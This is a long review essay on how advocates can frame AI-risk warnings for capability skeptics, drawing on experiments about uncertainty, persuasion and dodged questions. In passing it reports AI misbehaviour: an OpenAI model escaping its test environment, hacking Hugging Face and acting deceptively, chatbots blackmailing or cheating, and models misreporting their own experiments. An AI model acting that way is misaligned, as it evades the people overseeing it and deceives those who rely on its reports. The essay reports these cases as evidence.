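Advocates also have to decide how to admit that their own evidence is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of doing so. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

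The range made the figure seem less certain, as it should, but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the people who wrote the report. The statement without numbers reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a statement without numbers lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

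One of these experiments used figures on immigration, a subject that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but reacted to the admission of uncertainty the same way as everyone else. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article each saw one of three versions of a sentence about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

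Those experiments concerned the past and present, whereas an AI-risk message makes a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both kinds of claim early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and saying that the figure was uncertain without giving a range lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the statement without a range clearly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

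They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current daily number of deaths or a forecast for the following week of 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Forecasts and current figures produced the same pattern of trust, so the table combines them. Higher scores mean more trust.

| What readers saw beside the figure | Trust in the figure (van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment) | Trust in the report's writers (same experiment) | Trust in the figure (Kerr and colleagues, COVID-19 deaths) |
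|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.12 |
| A range | 4.31 | 4.58 | 4.23 |
| A statement that it could be higher or lower | 3.51 | 4.19 | 3.76 |

Neither of Kerr and colleagues' studies found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, but Lauren Howe and colleagues found in 2019 that it could. Americans who read a forecast of sea-level rise with a best case and a worst case trusted scientists more, and accepted the message more readily, than those who read the forecast alone. A worst case without a best case did not help. The benefit disappeared when the message also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

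For an advocate admitting uncertainty, giving a range with a central estimate therefore looks safer than saying "nobody knows how likely this is." In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure when it was given alone but not when it was given with a best estimate. A central estimate may also keep someone who hears "between 1 and 20 percent" from settling on 20. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* reports that, in earlier work, people who saw a range for a risk perceived more danger than people who saw a single number, and tended to treat the top of the range as the most reliable estimate.

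Averages also don't show how many people react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A skeptic who thinks talk of AI danger is marketing could easily be in the second group.

These experiments differ most from the AI case in the width of the range. The hospital figure's upper limit was about three and a half times its lower limit. In the 2023 study of AI forecasters, the median concerned participant's estimated probability of catastrophe was 250 times the median skeptic's. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made little difference, but nobody knows whether readers would accept a range as wide as the disagreement about AI. They might reasonably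 conclude that the estimate contained almost no information.

### Does the evidence persuade people, or the friendly tone?

A concession gives the reader information about AI and shows that the advocate has listened. It would help to know which of these persuades the reader. The best evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). American adults each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and why, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. They rated it again after an AI model argued against the theory in a live conversation.

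The first experiment had 1,290 participants. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which changes weakened the effect.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
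| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing the evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Its opening message scored about the same for rapport and common ground as in the standard version, so friendliness didn't make up for the missing evidence. When the AI aimed only to inform, it showed much less rapport but reduced belief by about as much as the standard version did.

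The second experiment, with 903 participants, is closer to a written appeal. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message lowered it by 11.8, and talking to the AI about an unrelated topic lowered it by only 1.4. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the conversation's effect. Unlike a leaflet, each message was written by the AI to answer one person's stated reasons. The messages are therefore good examples of refutational messages, and the result supports asking a skeptic for their reasons before arguing.

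The study can't rule out a modest role for rapport. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered most. No version tested a concession like "you're right about that, but". Still, conceding a point only to seem agreeable probably won't make an advocate much more persuasive.

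Telling participants that the AI wanted to change their minds did not detectably reduce its success, so an advocate with good evidence may gain little by hiding their aim.

### Capability skepticism is not a conspiracy belief

The evidence about conspiracy theories is not a reason to treat capability skeptics as irrational. A conspiracy theory blames an event on a secret plot by powerful people, while capability skepticism is an opinion about a technology. Skeptics are also right about some things, such as that AI is unreliable.

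The difference also affects which results apply to arguments about AI. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag stood out without wind can learn that it had a rod along the top. Similarly, if a skeptic says that AI has never found anything new, an advocate can cite the software vulnerabilities it has discovered. No comparable fact can show that a future system will escape human control, so the conspiracy study is more relevant to disputes about what AI can do now than to disputes about whether capable AI would lead to catastrophe.

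It also isn't clear that succeeding in making someone more worried about AI moves them toward the truth, whereas persuading them that NASA didn't fake the moon landings does. The same evidence might properly leave the advocate less worried.

One result may still apply to skeptics who have argued about AI before. In the second experiment, people changed their minds less if they thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak. Costello and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the evidence for the result was thin, but it fits common sense, since a skeptic who has heard several bad arguments for AI doom has some reason to expect the next one to be bad too.

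### Rewriting the sample message

The concessive sample message answers its own concession by saying that companies are spending heavily to fix AI's failures. That is a weak reply, because companies can spend heavily and get nowhere. The remark that AI systems "may go on failing for years" is also a bare admission of uncertainty, the kind that cost trust in the experiments. Here is a version that follows the research more closely:

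> Today's AI systems still fail at much of the work people give them. But METR, a nonprofit that tests them, finds that the best can complete about half of the week-long tasks it can check by computer, and that the length of tasks they can complete at this rate is doubling every four months or less. We think there is a 30 percent chance, with a range of 10 to 60 percent, that AI will outperform human experts at nearly everything by 2036. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and losing control of one could kill millions of people. Governments should require companies to pass independent tests before releasing a more capable model.

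The forecast is invented, and an advocate should replace it with one they can defend. The other changes have some support in O'Keefe's summary. Messages that named their sources were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.07 across 13 studies. The correlation was about 0.10 for stating the conclusion openly, and about the same for making a recommendation more specific. An advocate therefore has no good reason to hide the demand for tests or leave it vague, even with a reader who is likely to resist it.

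It is less certain whether the new reply counts as an answer. It shows only that the failures may not last, so the skeptic could still be right about today's systems. O'Keefe's averages don't show how readers respond to "true, but perhaps not for long".

The statement "Nobody yet knows how to control such a system" is a problem too, because it resembles the remark about storm surges that cancelled the benefit of a range in Howe and colleagues' experiment. But here the lack of knowledge is the danger, so the advocate can't drop the statement without dropping the argument. Readers might take it as a warning or as an admission that the advocate is guessing, and the research on uncertainty doesn't show which. It would help to add evidence, such as the fact that two models misreported their own experiments in Epoch AI's test, although that shows only that AI can be hard to supervise.

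The last sentence is a call for a law, and most of these experiments didn't measure support for laws. Kerr and van der Bles asked whether people trusted a number and its source, and Costello and colleagues asked whether people still believed a theory. Someone could trust the 30 percent estimate completely and still think compulsory tests would cost too much, or that the government would run them badly.

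## What have experiments on AI-risk messages found?

No published experiment seems to have compared conditional, concessive and categorical wording about AI risk, or to have reported separately how a message worked on people who doubt AI's capabilities. Researchers and campaigners have run other tests in which people read or heard about AI risk and then answered questions. Some of these tests provide indirect evidence about the effects of such wording, but advocates often draw stronger conclusions from them than the results support.

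### When counterarguments came without answers

The nearest thing to a test of concession is an unintended one in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. The unintended test was the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument without replying to them. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. People who lowered theirs often called the argument fairly compelling.

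AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

If people in the first poll had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would have occurred only about once in 80 tries, so the fall was probably real. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused it, because AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw them. The result fits the general finding that a message is less persuasive if it mentions an objection without answering it. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would have come close to testing the concessive framing, but AI Impacts reports no such poll.

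The main poll also included a dummy argument, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts presented this as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third worst at raising people's estimates but third best when people rated how compelling the arguments were. A campaign that picks messages by asking people what they find compelling could therefore pick one that doesn't change their minds.

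The question began "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology", so the median answer of 11 percent, given before people read anything, was conditional on that technology being developed.

### What one talk or one article changes

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title is a conditional, though its "then" part is categorical. Soares talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

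*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

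| What attendees had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can meaningfully shift people's view of the risk, particularly among newcomers. Their figures show that newcomers gave higher answers an hour later. But the study had no comparison group, the speaker helped write it, and people who have just heard someone argue for a conclusion may feel some pressure to agree. Attendees also described their earlier knowledge only after the event, and those who had changed their minds might have remembered knowing less than they did. The 20 percent of experts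 who lowered their estimates were two people, far too few to support a claim about experts.

Newcomers also differ from skeptics. The newcomers at Harvard arrived with about the same estimates as everyone else, and the audience as a whole was already very worried. Its median estimate was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People's estimates before the event did not predict who would change their estimates, which is mildly encouraging for advocates. Still, a low estimate can come from confidence that people will control AI as easily as from doubt that AI will become powerful, and Kestin and Soares didn't ask which.

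People who work on AI moved less when they read about the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on dangers from other technologies
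- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention catastrophe and served as the baseline

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but Field found no significant effect, and the four texts produced similar reactions. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

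Field instead reads the same survey as a sign that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because participants who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less concerned. Field recommends that advocates teach basic AI safety concepts first. But the correlations were weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risk. Either answer therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the other way around. The only part of the study that gave participants something to read barely changed their views.

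Longer readings had a clearer effect on the general public. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe risks, partly to check that a single session could change opinions at all. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

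After reading the packet, people on average viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed the average view than if it hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about people losing control of AI, the belief closest to catastrophic risk.

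In a pilot study by the advocate Noah C. Wilson, 52 percent of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Wilson infers that accessible information can meaningfully influence public opinion. That may be true, but the changes in belief could be small, since someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent might truthfully report being much more concerned. None of these studies followed people for long enough to see whether a change lasted.

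A debate can also move people the other way. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 percentage points toward LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners. Munk Debates says in a note that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the swing would also have been 3 points if 20 percent had switched to one side and 17 percent to the other. The voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the opening and final votes may not have come from the same people. The result is therefore weak evidence about which arguments work.

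### Changing the date or the wording

Categorical forecasts usually include a date, and advocates often hope that an early one will create urgency. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates worried slightly more about losing their jobs to automation. But according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

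Menon and Zhang's experiment was about jobs, so its results may not apply to catastrophe. If they do, an advocate who replaces "within ten years" with "if" loses less than they might fear, because stating a date doesn't seem to convince people that it is right. This is an inference, since the study compared one date with another and didn't test a version with "if".

Hou and colleagues' main experiment is the best evidence on the effect of wording alone. They took neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each. For instance, nobody understands how the models "think" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The 718 people who read these articles answered questions about 13 matters, including job losses, responsibility for harm and loss of control. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence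 favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 matters and was inconclusive on the other. They suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the content the same, whereas switching to a conditional or concessive framing changes what a message claims. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that the choice between framings is unimportant. It is better evidence against making small cosmetic edits, such as replacing "may" with "could".

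### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners care more about what people will do than about probability estimates. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report showing 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

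Jobs ranked first of the six themes and children second. The messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

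The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the policy think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They want strong rules on catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to lose, which makes the ranking more believable. Their question suits their purpose, but it measures what people say would move them to act, and nobody in the study had to sign anything. AI Impacts' music argument shows how far such preferences can be from any change in belief. Even on jobs, people in related focus groups cared a great deal but rarely connected the issue with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

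The method also only ranks the six themes, so one would have come last whether all of them or none had made people eager to act. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but a last-place ranking doesn't support a claim that strong. They explain the result with psychological theories, including one that people shut out reminders of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these apply in the case of AI.

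Their strategy is to mobilise people around everyday harms and hope that the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will also guard against catastrophe. They say that this depends on politics and could stall at measures like age limits for chatbots. The survey didn't test this strategy. Its comparison of two catastrophic themes may be more useful for addressing a capability skeptic. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, and building such a weapon with AI's help doesn't require a machine that outperforms everyone. However, the weapons theme appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and its popularity doesn't necessarily make it more plausible.

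In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested longer scripts on focus groups whose members used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script told the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

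The second script also contained a concession. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The concession may have helped, but nobody can tell, because Engagious also added the incident, removed the executives, and replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores. It credits the incident, which is plausible because a real event is evidence against the objection that the danger is imaginary. Skeptics who share Gebru and Bender's view that such incidents result from poor security would probably interpret the incident differently.

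Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its promises of rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Doubts about what AI can do seem to make optimists less persuasive, as well as people who warn of disaster. An advocate who concedes that AI is overhyped is therefore agreeing with what many listeners already think of AI companies' promises.

Quoting authorities also did badly in AI Impacts' polls, where the argument from expert opinion was the worst of the eleven at raising risk estimates. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, and many participants had started higher, so one reader suggested that they may have lowered their estimates to match. Field's experts, however, liked Russell's excerpt best. Perhaps experts respect a textbook author more than the public respects the head of an AI company, who has a commercial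 interest in AI.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of existential risk, however it is framed, because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it does in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would read alike.

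The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the same question gave a weaker result, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The existential headlines had no consistent effect on how people rated present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading a warning about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people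 care noticeably less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterward.

Advocates have overstated this finding. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. The objection concerns institutions as well as individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although voters can easily worry about two things at once, a government agency with 50 staff has to decide what they work on.

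The capability ratings are hard to apply to capability skeptics because Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which combines what AI can do with what it will do. They recognised this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The impact question may also be flawed, since people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is odd if they were taking the end of humanity literally.

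### Where capability skeptics appear in the data

Doubt about AI's capabilities is common. In Sweden, the survey *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that the public generally considers transformative AI unlikely. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Before reading anything, 42 percent of Field's sample agreed that it "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce it.

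Yet 77 percent of the same people agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Some may have answered carelessly, but the two views are compatible if the catastrophes they have in mind don't require such a system. One participant wrote that the real danger was slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone with that view already thinks AI is dangerous, and a long argument about superintelligence might only annoy them.

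Some participants' comments on the readings also show how skeptics react to a categorical forecast. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A conditional framing would avoid the first complaint but not the second.

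Field didn't report whether people who thought such AI was far away reacted differently to the texts, and the sample was probably too small to tell. If 42 percent of the 87 people who finished held that view, only about nine of them read each text.

Engagious' first round suggests that the answer may matter less for people's support for policies than for their beliefs. Participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more favorable toward specific measures than toward "more regulation" in general. If larger samples confirm this, an advocate who wants a skeptic's support for independent tests could ask for it without mentioning catastrophe. But participants were reacting to a script that also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children, and a skeptic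 who supports testing for those reasons may want quite different tests.

Hou and colleagues' data offer the best hint about whether worry about AI depends on believing in its capabilities. The researchers combined answers to six questions about work into one score, including whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The Doomsday packet probably didn't change this score, since the data were seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one, but its readers became more negative about AI's effect on society. People may therefore become more worried about AI without coming to think it more capable. The score is an imprecise measure of belief in AI's capabilities, because some of the questions were about whether people would want an AI doctor or teacher, not how good it would be.

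Hou and colleagues asked about doctors and teachers both before and after the reading, and published the anonymous answers. Anyone could therefore check whether the Doomsday readers who doubted that AI would match a doctor reacted differently from those who expected it to. With 97 readers, the comparison would detect only a large difference.

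## When do these framings sound evasive?

A skeptic asks whether AI will become dangerous, and an advocate replies, "If it becomes capable enough, yes." The reply may be honest, but it answers a slightly different question. Skeptics have made four complaints about such answers, and each needs a different reply.

### "Nothing could ever prove you wrong"

The most detailed version of this complaint comes from the three founders of Mechanize, who don't doubt AI's capabilities. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they asked for falsifiable predictions about earlier systems and said the book made none.

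Barnett and colleagues also objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the existing evidence. In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares count cases of chatbots blackmailing people or cheating as support for their theory that AI develops alien drives. When chatbots are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training made them sound friendly, which reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

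Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a system trained to sound friendly will do so whatever its goals are. Misbehaviour that survives the training can therefore be stronger evidence about those goals than friendliness is. But if blackmail makes their theory more likely, every new model that has the chance to blackmail someone and doesn't must make it at least slightly less likely. An advocate who never mentions this second kind of evidence can fairly be called evasive.

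Skeptics add that the condition "if capabilities keep improving" has no end date. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a polemical newsletter article, describes a pattern in which layoffs count as proof of the danger, and a lack of layoffs counts as proof that the catastrophe is "merely delayed".

The best reply is that a conditional can be tested even though it doesn't predict when, or whether, its condition will be met. "If the dam breaks, the town will flood" has no date, so waiting can't refute it, but a survey of the valley can. The equivalent for AI is to check in weaker systems whether greater capability makes a model harder to control. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That is possible, but an advocate who relies on it has neither a deadline nor a test to offer, and can't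 expect to persuade many people.

The critics are forecasting too. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, points out that Barnett and colleagues expect safety work to succeed. Their evidence is that chatbots became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released models, found problems and fixed them. That evidence is real, but it also comes from systems too weak to overpower anyone.

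### "You defend a small claim and demand a large policy"

Philosophers call this move a motte-and-bailey, after a castle whose owner enjoys the open land but retreats to a fortified mound when attacked. Here the mound is the claim that "AI could be dangerous if it became much more capable", and the open land is the call for a worldwide halt to AI development. The Dossier objects to this slide from "take it seriously" to emergency powers over an industry. It resembles the foreshortening Nordmann described, except that the advocate may know the "if" is still open.

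A modest claim can still justify a modest request, within limits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. Compulsory tests would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, while a halt would cost $2 trillion and remove nine-tenths. Taken separately, the tests are worth their cost to anyone whose unconditional estimate of the risk is above 0.1 percent, and the halt to anyone above about 2.2 percent. The skeptic who reached an estimate of 2 percent by accepting the worried person's view of what follows from dangerous capabilities has reason to support the tests but not the halt. The firm skeptic, at 0.02 percent, has reason to support neither.

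The complaint that these framings are evasive is correct whenever an advocate wins agreement to the conditional and then asks for a halt without arguing that the capability is likely. But advocates may still ask for some things before they have proved that dangerous AI is coming.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects more broadly that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy because their accuracy can't be estimated, and that experts tend to overrate risks from their own field. That tendency is a reason to lower experts' estimates somewhat. But if nobody can forecast that far ahead, the skeptic's low estimate is no better supported than the advocate's high one. The objection works better as an argument for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

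### "You don't believe your own 'if'"

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 90 percent chance of dangerous AI within five years, but tells a skeptic, "If AI ever became that powerful, we would need rules." The statement is true, but the skeptic will think the advocate is undecided about whether AI will get there.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner where caution made the guests less frank about AI than the elected official they were with. He encouraged the others to speak their minds, but the boldest remark any of them made was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping people out, starting in as little as three years.

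*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) makes a similar criticism of staff at AI companies. It argues that many who joined to make AI safer privately think the race between companies is unacceptably likely to end in disaster and would prefer a ban, and that they should therefore say so publicly.

People often assume things for the sake of argument, and an "if" isn't deceptive when everyone can see what the speaker is doing. Turing told his listeners that he was doing it. An advocate may also want to discuss consequences separately because they and the skeptic can make progress there. The "if" becomes evasive when the advocate won't give their own estimate if asked, or when the skeptic would feel misled after reading what the advocate writes to colleagues. A concession can also mislead, if the advocate grants a limit that they know newer models have overcome.

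### "Your warning is still an advertisement"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes the term from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses it in discussing Meta. Investors like the idea that Meta can make people buy almost anything, so a critic who warns of Meta's "mind-control ray" is repeating Meta's pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as a guest, applies the idea to warnings of AI doom.

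In her November talk, Watters said that people who warn of doom vastly exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. She also argued more broadly that the industry's promoters tell people to surrender to the inevitable, "whether it's doom or abundance", when people have a choice.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the vocabulary of such warnings, including the talk of breakouts and "rogue agency" after AI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face. President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September, which Sinha also mentions, help the critics' case more than any choice of metaphor. Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". A government that hears "if anyone builds this, they could overpower everyone else" may conclude that it should build it first.

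The factual part of this complaint has become weak. Anyone who thinks warnings vastly exaggerate AI's abilities has to explain how AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that the media are full of hype, but also that "we KNOW" AI tools are useful for historical research. He thinks people trust their experience of a technology more than the hype about it.

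A conditional framing handles the objection about inevitability better than a categorical one. "If companies build such systems" allows that they might not, or that governments might stop them, while the "once" in ControlAI's suggested wording does not. An advocate speaking to people who share Watters's view should say who decides whether the systems get built. This won't remove the objection about who profits, because even a conditional warning describes the companies' future product as immensely powerful.

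### Do listeners notice a dodge?

The experiments that come closest to testing whether conditional warnings sound evasive are about politicians. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute mock debate. Some viewers heard the moderator ask a speaker about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drugs, but the speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Viewers then had to pick the moderator's question from four options.

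Among viewers given no special instructions, 88 percent of those who heard the health-care question identified it correctly. Only 39 percent of those who heard the drugs question did, and many of the others thought the question had been about health care. When Rogers and Norton told viewers beforehand to watch whether the speakers answered the question, the share who correctly identified the drugs question rose to 69 percent.

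Two more experiments, with 243 and 275 people, also measured what listeners thought of the speaker. The rating combined trust, liking, honesty and ability on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Experiment | What the speaker did | Listeners who recalled the question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Answered a very different question, about terrorism policy versus health care | 70% | 2.75 |
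| Third | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |
| Third | Answered the question with pauses and "um"s | 84% | 2.78 |

Answering a similar question did no detectable damage to the speaker's rating, but stumbling through an honest answer did.

"Will AI become dangerous?" and "What would happen if it did?" are at least as similar as drugs and health care, so a general audience may not notice when an advocate switches between them. A capability skeptic probably will, because they care about the question the advocate skipped. The switch is even easier to notice in writing. In Rogers and Norton's fourth experiment, keeping the question on the screen raised recall of it after a dodge from 39 to 88 percent, and an online thread similarly keeps the skeptic's question in view.

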